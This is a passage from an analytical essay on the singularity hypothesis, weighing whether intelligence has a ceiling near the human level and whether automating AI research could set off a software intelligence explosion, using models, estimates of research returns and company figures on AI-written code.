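If ten tests are uncorrelated, the first component explains only 10% of the variance in scores. A correlation of 0.3 between every pair of tests raises that share to 37%, and reaching 85% would take a correlation of about 0.83. Pinker is right that a statistician can always extract such a component, but nothing guarantees that it will be so large. On Ilić's leaderboards, a model's scores on some tests strongly predicted its scores on the rest.

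Part of that figure has more ordinary explanations. Leaderboards contain many slightly altered copies of the same few models, so the sample is smaller than it looks. They also mix tiny models with huge ones. A group that included toddlers and university students would also show a very large general factor, because abilities of every kind improve with age. Model size explains some of the pattern, since Ilić found a correlation of 0.49 between size and the general factor. The tests were all written ones, so they provide no evidence on whether the same factor extends to robotics.

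A single general factor does not fit every sample best. Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, examined 29 language models on 27 tasks and found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling) described the results better than one. Their sample was small, but the result is a reason not to assume that a general factor will always appear.

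Alexander has a good answer to Pinker's example of the 1970s programs, which did well on one test and failed at nearly everything else. The language models that are best at translation are also among the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training in these skills. Whether abilities rise together depends on the kind of system, and in language models they largely do. Pinker's description of each AI system in 2018 as an "idiot savant" therefore no longer fits the leading ones.

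However, improvement alone does not show that models will surpass people, because every generation could improve on the last and still approach a limit below the human level. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, and says only that nobody has a compelling reason to expect this at any particular point. The correlations between abilities might also weaken. If developers trained models mainly on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, those abilities could improve much faster than the others.

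### Which abilities a singularity needs

An intelligence explosion requires machines that are better than people at building AI, and whose successors are better at it still. These machines could be worse than people at other things, such as bringing up children. Chalmers makes this explicit in his second version of the argument, which replaces general intelligence with a particular capacity such as programming ability.

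This version also supplies a scale. A researcher can measure how much computing power a new training method needs to reach a given benchmark score, or how many months a team of AI systems takes to halve that amount. Both measures can keep improving after every human has fallen behind, and nobody has to decide whether the team is "twice as intelligent" as the people it replaced. Chess ratings show that such a scale can extend beyond the best human. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 91% of the available points in a match, and the same rule applies to two programs that no person can beat.

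AI research requires several skills, including programming, mathematics, choosing which experiments are worth running and noticing when a result is misleading. The progress of a system that excelled at the first two but was poor at the others would still depend partly on human colleagues. Pinker's question about which problems a mechanism can solve is useful here, but his sceptical conclusion would follow only if machines could never acquire some skill that AI research needs, and he does not identify one.

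Chalmers also has to assume that as machines get better at building AI, their other capacities will improve too. The general factor in language models makes this plausible for written intellectual work. Even if the assumption fails, a system that excelled at AI research could still produce superintelligence by building a separate specialist system for each task, much as human engineers build separate machines for translation and protein prediction. The result would be a very large collection of gadgets, as Pinker expects, and each could be better than any person at its job.

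Aaronson made a similar point in 2022. He imagined that every AI remains confined to a narrow goal, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis or writing a popular book about cognitive science, but that for any such goal, an AI with enough training data outperforms the best humans. People would then face machines that beat them at every well-defined intellectual task, whether or not anyone agreed to call the collection intelligent. The argument is weakest where training data is scarce. Chip design and mathematics provide plenty of examples or automatic checks, but some important tasks, such as founding a new science, have few precedents.

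## Whether there is room far above the human level

A machine could match people at every intellectual task and then improve no further, or only a little. A ceiling at the human level would make the extension premise false, and a slightly higher one would make the amplification premise false. Sceptics have proposed several ceilings, some on how intelligent a machine could become and others on how much it could achieve by being more intelligent. Every real process has limits, so these proposals count against a singularity only if the ceiling is low.

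### McDermott's shrinking gains

Drew McDermott made the most general argument for a ceiling. In *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers* (2012), he rejected the amplification premise, arguing that a series of improvements, "each exponentially smaller than the previous one, will reach a limit".

If the first human-level system scores 100 on some scale and later generations add 20, 10, 5 and so on, with the gain halving each time, no machine ever passes 140. If each generation instead adds 10, scores reach 1,000 after 90 generations and eventually pass any level.

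Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked the minimum gain, δ, that the argument stipulates for every generation. If δ is 10, the halving series breaks this rule at the third generation, which gains only 5, so the series is not a counterexample to the argument's logic. But Chalmers accepted that a critic can still doubt whether each real system could create a successor better than itself by at least δ.

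Even if gains shrink, the limit may be far away. If intelligence starts at 100, the first gain is 20 and each later gain is 90% of the last, intelligence approaches 300. If each is 99% of the last, it approaches 2,100. Some shrinking gains add up to a total that has no limit. If the nth gain is 20/n, so that the gains are 20, 10, 6.7, 5 and so on, intelligence eventually passes any level, although it takes 83 generations to pass 200 and 12,367 to pass 300. So a sceptic needs evidence of how fast the gains shrink, and McDermott's formal point provides none.

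McDermott also argued that no method of improving AI works without limit. Chalmers agreed that a single method was unlikely to lead to superintelligence. But one method only has to produce systems slightly more intelligent than people, and he expected those systems to come up with new methods. The history of aircraft fits both views. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Alexander, 2026) describes how each type of engine improved until it neared its limits and a better type replaced it. Eventually nobody had enough reason to pay for the next type, and the airspeed record has stayed at about 3,500 kilometres per hour, which is about 80 times the speed of the fastest human sprinter.

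### Physical limits and energy

Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot and later turned to neuroscience, told *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008 that he expected no singularity because there are limits to how big and fast computers can be. He said that computers which design faster computers might speed up progress for a while, but that people would eventually have reached the same limits without them. Hawkins is right that such limits exist, but he did not show that they are close to the human level.

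Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, tried to put numbers on the problem. They do not think that superintelligence is impossible in principle, only that it would need far more energy than present chips could ever get. Their formula is:

E = E_brain × f × G × s

E_brain is the power a human brain uses, about 12 watts. f is how many times less efficient computers are than brains, G is the number of human brains the machine has to match, and s is how far it has to surpass them. s is set at 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

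The estimate of f comes from the Blue Brain Project, which simulates mouse brain tissue in great biological detail. Its simulation of 10 million neurons used about 270 kilowatts and ran about 30,000 times slower than real tissue. Stiefel and Coggan scaled this up to a human brain and got an f of 2.7 × 10^13. By this estimate, a machine that surpassed one person would need 9.7 × 10^14 watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. A machine that surpassed all eight billion people together would need 7.8 × 10^24 watts.

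Stiefel and Coggan's figures are inconsistent. They also calculate that one second of simulated human thought would take 7.7 × 10^13 joules. A real brain uses 12 joules in that time, so f should be about 6.5 × 10^12, roughly a quarter of the value in the formula. Even with this correction, a machine that surpassed one person would need about 190 times the US generating capacity. But they also consider the possibility that leaving out biological detail would make the computation a thousand times less demanding, and say that this would not solve the problem. With the corrected f, it would reduce the requirement to about 230 gigawatts, or a fifth of US capacity, which is enormous but not impossible.

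Present data centres provide a better test. The research group Epoch AI, in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, estimated in September that the largest one in operation, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of power for its computers. By Stiefel and Coggan's formula, a machine that only equalled one person would need about 340,000 times as much power. The whole US generating capacity would supply less than half of one per cent of that. Yet AI systems that run on ordinary data centres already outperform most people at most well-defined intellectual tasks.

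Stiefel and Coggan could answer that these systems are not truly equivalent to people, because they assume that equal intelligence requires equally complex computation. They compare this to pulling a cart, which takes the same work whether an ox or a car does it. But the energy an intellectual task requires depends heavily on the method. A pocket calculator can multiply two ten-digit numbers with far less than a joule, whereas a detailed simulation of a person doing the same multiplication would use 7.7 × 10^13 joules every second. Sandberg (2016) argues more generally in *Energetics of the brain and AI* that a newly designed AI might process high-level representations directly, so its energy needs may have little to do with the energy needed to imitate billions of neurons.

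Physics sets much higher limits. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. Frontier, the fastest supercomputer when Stiefel and Coggan wrote, used about four billion times that much energy for each arithmetic operation. An operation erases many bits, and reliable circuits need a safety margin, so engineers cannot close the whole gap, but they still have plenty of room to improve energy efficiency.

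The brain may be nearer to its limits. *Brain Efficiency* argues that the brain's wiring uses at most about ten times the minimum energy needed to carry its signals, given its layout. Even if machines never became more efficient than the brain, they could use far more power. Colossus 2's power supply could run 79 million brains at 12 watts each. Energy limits would therefore allow a machine vastly larger than any human mind, though size alone might not make it more intelligent.

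### The need for observation and experiment

Pinker argued for a different limit in Walker's podcast *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. He said that a machine cannot deduce everything it needs to know, so it has to explore the world, and some of that work, such as clinical trials, cannot be rushed. He concluded that runaway AI which could know and do anything was a remote prospect. The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, agreed. To improve its hardware, Deutsch said, an AI would have to do experiments, which take time however fast it thinks.

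This is a strong objection to the idea that a superintelligence could transform the world overnight. But it applies more to the speed of learning than to the level a machine could eventually reach, and a more intelligent researcher could still make better use of each experiment. Suppose that one of 20 candidate drugs works and that researchers test them one at a time, in two-year trials. On average, they will need 10.5 trials, or 21 years. Faster thinking does not shorten the trials. But a more intelligent researcher might use existing data to rule out 16 of the candidates, and would then need only 2.5 trials on average, or five years. Even a researcher who picked the right drug at once would need two years, so intelligence can speed up this project by at most about tenfold.

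Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a similar figure for biology as a whole in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He guessed that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He described such limits as diminishing returns to intelligence, meaning that once a machine is intelligent enough, its progress depends mainly on factors such as how fast cells grow, how much data exists and what people will permit.

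The returns to intelligence diminish at different points in different fields. Adults can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no superintelligence could beat a careful adult at it. Mathematics is at the other extreme, since mathematicians need no laboratories. Physics is in between. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory, and Albert Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915 without new observations. Nobody knows how many other discoveries are possible from existing data. Pinker's argument would imply a low limit on machines' abilities only if people had already learned most of what they can from their observations.

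### Chaos

Chaotic systems limit prediction even for someone who knows the laws governing them. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days and the first measurements are a thousand times more accurate than the forecast has to be, the forecast becomes useless after about ten doublings, or 20 days. Instruments a thousand times better would extend the forecast to 40 days, and instruments a million times better only to 60. More intelligence would help even less if people already had a good model of the system.

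So a superintelligence might forecast some things only slightly further ahead than people do. But many tasks do not require long forecasts. A pilot can keep an aircraft on course with small, frequent corrections, without predicting every gust of wind. Chaos can even make control easier, since a tiny push can have a large effect. The physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed in 1990 how to stabilise a chaotic system with small, well-timed adjustments. Chaos therefore rules out a machine that foresees everything, but neither Good nor Chalmers requires such a machine, and chaos does little to stop a machine from designing better machines.

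### Human-made training data

Language models learn from text that people wrote, which suggests another ceiling. A system that learns only by imitating people might never become better than they are. Developers might also run out of good text to train on. Alexander mentions these "data walls" as a real source of uncertainty. Researchers have kept finding new ways to generate data, but he does not know how long they can continue.

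Learning by imitation limits a model less than it seems to. A model learns from millions of people, and their mistakes partly cancel out. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. A group led by Edwin Zhang found a similar effect in 2024, when a network they trained on records of chess games sometimes played better than every player in its training data. Predicting text can also take more skill than writing it. Anyone can multiply two large prime numbers and write down the product followed by the primes, but a model that has to predict the primes must factor the product, which is much harder.

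Even if the imitation ceiling were real, a machine could match the best human in every subject, which no one has ever done, and it could run fast and in many copies. Such a machine would be well above any individual human, although well below the superintelligence in Chalmers's argument.

Machines can also learn without human examples. In 2017 a DeepMind team led by David Silver described AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with only the rules of Go and learned by playing against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. People had studied Go for more than two thousand years, yet their best play was far below what is possible. The program also passed through the range of human ability within hours and showed no sign of slowing down there.

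Go is an unusually favourable case. Its rules are exact, a computer can tell who has won, and a program can play as many games as it needs. Work in mathematics and programming can also be checked automatically. A political strategy or a theory of history is much harder to check this way, so the limits of human data may matter more there. Self-play can also leave strange gaps in a program's play. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games by exploiting a weakness that another computer program had found.

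### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch believes that human-level AI is possible but that it could not be fundamentally more intelligent than people. Patel, in *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview, asked him why. Deutsch's argument is roughly as follows:

1. A brain is a universal computer, so it can run any program that any other computer can, apart from limits on speed and memory.
2. People can use technology to increase their own speed and memory as far as any machine's.
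3. No special hardware is necessary for any kind of thought, because an artificial device could compute whatever signals that hardware sends to the rest of the brain.
4. So there is no explanation that a machine could understand and people, suitably augmented, could not.

Deutsch calls people "universal explainers" for this reason. He rejects the comparison of humans to ants, which suggests that a superintelligence might have ideas that humans could never understand.

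Patel objected that some people seem unable to understand things that other people can. He pointed out that more than a fifth of Americans score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, meaning they cannot add up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether these people could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch answered that, except in cases of brain damage, such differences are in people's software, meaning their knowledge, culture and interests. Patel replied that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQs, which he said is easier to explain by differences in hardware. Deutsch suggested that some unknown feature of how adults treat these twins as children might explain the similarity.

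They did not settle the matter, but the singularity argument does not depend on it. Engineers can change a machine's software as well as its hardware. If a better program makes one mind far more capable than another, that mind is more intelligent by Chalmers's behavioural definition. Deutsch guesses that a surgeon who could rewire an ape's brain, neuron by neuron, could give it a fully human intellect. So on his view, new software can make much the same hardware far more capable. He denies that another such jump is possible, because he thinks a mind that can explain anything has nothing further to reach.

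This argument is about what a mind can understand in principle, but what it does in practice also depends on its speed and memory. The Frontier supercomputer carried out 1.685 × 10^18 operations per second. A person doing one operation per second on paper would take about 53 billion years, nearly four times the age of the universe, to reproduce one second of its work. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* argues that limits on quantity are in effect limits on quality, because a finite mind can hold only theories below some size. Being universal also does not give a mind good ideas. In the podcast with Pinker, Deutsch himself said that the hard part would be creating the knowledge to write the right program. One universal computer can be much better than another at creating such knowledge.

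Deutsch's second step is also optimistic, and Patel doubted that people could expand their brains' speed and memory so easily. If they could not, machines would surpass them even if the rest of the argument were sound. If they could, the augmented people would be far more intelligent than anyone alive today, which is one of Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence. So Deutsch's argument, if correct, rules out a machine with ideas that no person could ever grasp, but it sets no limit on how much faster or larger a mind could become.

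### Whether evolution stopped near the top

None of these arguments explains why the ceiling should be near the human level in particular. Chalmers thought this would be a strange coincidence. People were probably the first animals on Earth intelligent enough to build a civilisation, so they may be close to the minimum intelligence required. McDermott himself found it unlikely that the minimum was also the maximum, and allowed that machines might go somewhat beyond people. Chalmers added that it would be surprising if the maximum were even close to the human level, because evolution has tried only a few of the vast number of possible designs. In Edge's *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, he calls all the human minds that have ever existed "just the tiniest corner of this space of possible minds".

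The size of that space is weaker evidence than it appears, since nearly all possible programs do nothing useful. Better evidence is that the human brain has limits unrelated to intelligence. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and the body has to feed the brain. Nerve signals travel at no more than about 120 metres per second, while signals in an optical fibre travel over a million times faster. A machine in a data centre has none of these limits.

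But removing a restriction does not guarantee an improvement. An elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human's and has more neurons, most of them in the cerebellum, but elephants are not more intelligent than people. Extra size helps only a mind that is organised to use it. Larger language models have generally been more capable, which is some evidence that engineers can find such designs, but it does not show how far the trend extends.

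Chalmers also argued that even if human thinking is close to the best possible, speed and numbers alone might produce something very close to superintelligence. He imagined a being that achieved in one second what the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, achieved with hundreds of geniuses over five years. Even if such a being were not as far above people as people are above mice, he wrote, it would at least be as far above people as people are above dogs. Doing five years' work in one second requires a speed-up of about 160 million times. Pinker's point about experiments limits this example, because much of the Manhattan Project's time went on building factories and producing uranium and plutonium. A fast mind could do the project's calculations in a second but would still have to wait for the materials.

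### Predicting where progress levels off

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander accepts the common argument that exponential growth always turns into an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, but thinks people are bad at predicting when it will flatten. For example, forecasters repeatedly expected the growth of solar power to slow, but it continued. In early 2026 a team from the Wharton School fitted curves to a measure of AI capabilities by the evaluation organisation METR and predicted that progress would flatten. According to Alexander, the next model released showed that they had expected this too soon.

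Predictions of a ceiling in AI have a similar record. Lovely (2026), in *Why Deep Learning Hasn't Hit a Wall*, traces the claim that deep learning has "hit a wall" to an essay by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in March 2022, a year before GPT-4 came out, and describes the claim's return in late 2024. Lovely concludes only that nobody knows when AI will stop improving.

These examples show that a flattening curve is hard to predict, but Alexander chose them because the forecasters were wrong. Other trends did flatten, including the clock speeds of desktop processors, which rose rapidly for decades and then levelled off at a few gigahertz in about 2005, when faster chips became too hot. Chip designers then ran many processors side by side, and total computing power kept growing. This history gives sceptics a precedent for a sudden halt and optimists an example of engineers finding another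 method.

Alexander argued to Pinker that nobody has a compelling reason to put the limit on intelligence in any particular place. This is a good reply to someone who claims to know that there is little room above the human level, but it isn't evidence that the room extends as far as superintelligence, because the limit could still be fairly low.

Alexander's essay on sigmoids recommends Lindy's law for cases of complete ignorance. Under this rule of thumb, a process will on average continue for about as long as it has already lasted, so the estimate depends on when the process began. The rule suggests about 14 more years of progress if the count starts in 2012, when a neural network first won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and 70 if it starts in 1956, when AI research got its name. The rule does not estimate how intelligent machines would be by the end.

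## Whether AI progress could run away before superintelligence exists

The people who improve AI today have ordinary human intelligence. If machines could do the same research about as well, and a company could run millions of copies of them, AI progress might run away while each machine was still only about as capable as a person. Sceptics often assume that superintelligence has to come first, and that an intelligence explosion is therefore at least as remote, because Good's argument begins with a machine that already surpasses everyone.

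Even if this reply succeeds, a proof that superintelligence is impossible would rule out a singularity, because a singularity ends in superintelligence. The reply assumes that people can build machines that match human AI researchers, which some sceptics deny. It applies to sceptics who accept that such machines are possible but think nothing dramatic can happen until a far more intelligent one exists.

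### Solomonoff's artificial scientists

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff made an early version of the argument in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), which listed several milestones. One was a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in fields such as mathematics and computer science. The next was a machine with the capacity of the whole community of computer scientists. He expected the second within about ten years of the first, because by then people could afford ten thousand copies of the first machine. None of the copies would have to be more intelligent than a human scientist.

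He then worked out how fast this community would grow. Let c be its size, counting people and machines, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R be the rate of spending on new machines. Then:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In the first equation, spending adds artificial scientists, and adds more when computing is cheaper. In the second, the price of computing falls faster when more scientists work on it. Solomonoff assumed that the price halved every four years, which makes A about 0.17. A community twice as large would halve it every two years. With any positive rate of spending, c reaches infinity in a finite time. If each year's spending is a tenth of what a full artificial community costs at the start, this "infinity point" arrives after about 11 years.

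Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, and guessed that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He also pointed out that computing had kept getting cheaper only because of radically new technologies, such as the transistor and the integrated circuit. A more basic weakness is that his second equation assumes every halving of the price takes the same amount of research as the one before. Later models allow for progress getting harder.

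### A model of the feedback loop

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers what would happen if AI systems could do every task in AI research and development (R&D) while the amount of computer hardware stayed fixed. Progress would have to come from software, which includes algorithms, training methods, data and the tools a model uses. If better software halves the computing power needed to run each AI researcher, the same hardware can run twice as many, and they can improve the software further. This loop doesn't require new factories, so it could run much faster than Solomonoff's.

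Eth and Davidson illustrate the loop with an example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the computers can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, it lasts three months, and if the one after that takes 18, it lasts four and a half, so progress slows. If the doublings instead take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 2 months, 1.5 months and just over one month. Improvements become harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates in the second because the work needed for each doubling grows more slowly than the workforce does.

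The variable r expresses this more generally. It is the number of times that software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of software quality therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. If AI labour grows in step with software quality, twice as many researchers are available to do it, so the time required is multiplied by

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

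This is less than 1 if r is above 1, and more than 1 if r is below 1. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes one month.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for 5 doublings (32-fold) | Time for 10 doublings (1,024-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 9.9 months | 53.5 months |
| 1 | the same | 5 months | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 4.0 months | 6.3 months |

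If r stayed at 1.2 forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into about nine months. But r has to fall eventually, because physical limits restrict what software can do on fixed hardware.

If r = 0.7, progress slows down, but software still improves about thirtyfold within a year. Forethought estimates very roughly that this is similar to the current yearly gain in AI capacity from hardware and software combined. This improvement would come when machines could already do all of AI research, so even a loop too weak to run away might carry them well past human researchers.

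An r slightly above 1 produces only a mild acceleration. If r is 1.2, progress becomes ten times as fast only after about 20 doublings, when the software is about a million times better than at the start. If software can't improve that much, the acceleration will end sooner.

### The first automated workforce

The loop could start with a very large workforce. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate its size in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, in a day, and a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a working day. That gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, while the leading companies employ only thousands. Chan and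 colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction.

This assumes that expert-level AI researchers will need no more computation to run than today's models. They might need much more at first. Forethought mentions that an early system might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people. That would delay the explosion until the software became more efficient.

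Chan and colleagues calculate that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. They assume that software quality now doubles every 4.5 months and that r is about 1.4, their average of estimates for three fields of AI.

Those estimates oddly imply that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by about 2.6. Chan and colleagues expect additional researchers to get in each other's way or duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number should less than double the pace. If the pace exactly doubled and r stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months. The calculation is therefore sensitive to more than the value of r, although 23 months would still be very fast.

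### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r in advance by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. Forethought collected estimates from Epoch AI. The central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of optimisation), 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning requires, and 3.5 for programs that solve satisfiability problems. The range for image recognition was 0.8 to 2.4.

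Eth and Davidson then made two large adjustments to the estimate. They first raised it to a best guess of 1 to 4, because the figures leave out new capabilities and improvements made after a model's main training. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because rapidly growing hardware had helped past progress in software. The final range includes the threshold of 1, so this analysis doesn't settle whether progress would accelerate.

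More recent estimates are somewhat higher but also uncertain. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, say experts disagree because strong evidence is lacking. According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last excludes values below 1.

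Estimates of r could be too high or too low. Some inventions, such as the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), help large models much more than small ones, so some gains credited to researchers may have depended on larger computers. In that case, r would be lower on fixed hardware. The number of authors publishing in a field is also a crude measure of research effort. But most estimates leave out gains from better tools and from training after the main run. They also treat a more capable AI researcher as equivalent to several ordinary ones. If a genius can make discoveries that no number of mediocre researchers would make, improvements in ability are worth more than these estimates assume.

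### Thorstad and the difficulty of finding new ideas

The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most thorough case against this kind of growth, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022). He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. But he denies that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude greater than ours. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that its defenders have supplied very little.

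Thorstad's main reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. He also cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, which examined Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The paper found that research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at the same rate only because the industry put in about 18 times as much research.

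This is strong evidence against the models of Solomonoff and Bostrom. Under Solomonoff's second equation, 18 times as much research should have made computing improve 18 times as fast. In Bostrom's best-known calculation, intelligence approaches infinity after 18 months. He assumes that roughly constant effort produced the past doublings, and concludes that improvements become easier as machines become more capable. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, so improvements were becoming harder.

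The finding is much less damaging to the model that uses r, which already includes the growing difficulty of research. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 amounts to about 21 doublings, while an 18-fold increase in research is just over four. Chips therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort, so r was roughly 5. Forethought reports similar figures, about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for the graphics chips used in AI. So if chips had been able to do all the research on chips, with no other obstacles, progress would have accelerated despite the 18-fold fall in productivity.

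Software may resemble drugs more than chips. Thorstad could also object that estimates of r come from a young field in which easy discoveries were still plentiful. He makes this objection to Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person, which concerns a single moment near the beginning of computing and doesn't show whether such returns last through many generations of machines. Forethought accepts, as do Chan and colleagues, that r will eventually fall below 1, but nobody knows how much software will have improved by then.

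Thorstad also argues that performance grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

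Whether progress looks steady or exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. A steady rise in a player's chess rating, for example, is an exponential rise in the player's odds against a given opponent. The model also doesn't require intelligence to keep pace with computing power. If software becomes twice as efficient, twice as many AI researchers can run on the same machines, even if none is more intelligent.

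But a larger number of human-level researchers is at most a collective superintelligence. To reach the kind of superintelligence in Chalmers's argument, the workforce has to produce better researchers as well as more of them. Chan and colleagues admit that it is unclear how to convert improvements in ability into an equivalent number of people. Thorstad's objection is still a good one at that point.

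Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence also applies less to Chan and colleagues than to his original targets. They define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of progress into months, and conclude only that the existing evidence is consistent with one. Such an acceleration could happen and then fade long before machines exceeded people in intelligence by as much as people exceed mice. Neither Forethought's report nor Chan and colleagues' paper cites Thorstad, so the two sides have not yet argued directly.

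### Bottlenecks

A process can speed up only as much as its slowest parts allow. Thorstad gives the example of an algorithm in which nine-tenths of the work can be made faster and the rest cannot. Even if that nine-tenths took no time, the algorithm would be only ten times as fast. The same is true of a laboratory in which people still do a tenth of the research. Thorstad thinks it implausible that AI developers could overcome every major bottleneck at once.

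However, the limit rises as automation spreads. If people did only 1% of the work, research could be up to a hundred times as fast. Even a tenfold acceleration would fit a decade of progress into a year. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Davidson and others in which fast enough automation of both hardware and software research could in principle trigger an explosion despite such bottlenecks. They add that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would slow progress.

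Computing power is probably the most serious bottleneck, because AI researchers have to test their ideas and a million more researchers would have to share the same computers. Forethought gives several reasons why this may not stop progress. More efficient software reduces the computing power that experiments need. Researchers can try ideas on small models and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers could also design experiments more carefully and end them as soon as the result was clear.

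The first reason fails if experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Suppose a useful experiment takes a hundredth of the computing power of the largest training run a company can afford. On fixed hardware, the company can run a hundred such experiments in place of one training run. Better algorithms would make both the experiments and the training run more effective, but the company could still run only a hundred experiments. Analysis by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, which Chan and colleagues cite, suggests that a software explosion is impossible under this condition. Whether the condition holds depends on how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and the evidence on that is mixed.

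Training also takes time, and the largest runs can last three months or more. If every generation of AI took three months to train and was twice as good as the last, software would improve 16-fold a year, but that rate would never increase. Forethought replies that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for instance, could cut a run to a third of its length and leave a tenfold gain for a better model. Developers can also improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, though Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far these methods can go.

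A shortage of data could limit how many fields an intelligence explosion reaches. AI researchers can quickly find out whether a change to a program helped, which gives them new data to learn from, but fields such as biology rely on slower feedback. Machines might therefore become superhuman at AI research well before they do in other subjects.

### How much AI research is automated

The leading companies now publish figures on their own use of AI in research. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that as of May, the company's AI, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to its main codebase. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark say this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain. In a March poll of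 130 research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with AI as without it. Favaro and Clark suspect the true figure was somewhat lower.

By September, Anthropic had a broader measure, the share of its R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% to 26% between March and August. None of the work counted as fully autonomous (EconoTimes, *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous*, 2026).

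OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 working days of AI effort for every working day of human labour. Until June, the AI systems had worked fewer total hours than the people. Google has reported that it uses AI, to varying degrees, in almost all work that involves writing code, technical design or generating research ideas.

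These figures measure activity more than progress. An AI system's day of work may be worth much more or much less than a person's. OpenAI found that people still had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. It also found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the systems wrote. Researchers ran more experiments than ever, but they also had much more computing power than the year before. Both companies say that people still set the direction of research.

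Choosing what to work on is the main skill machines would still need for full automation. Anthropic tested a small part of it by asking Claude what to do next at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 beat it 64%. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The models improved, but Anthropic had picked the first set of moments because people did badly in them, so the test does not show that Claude has better judgement than a researcher.

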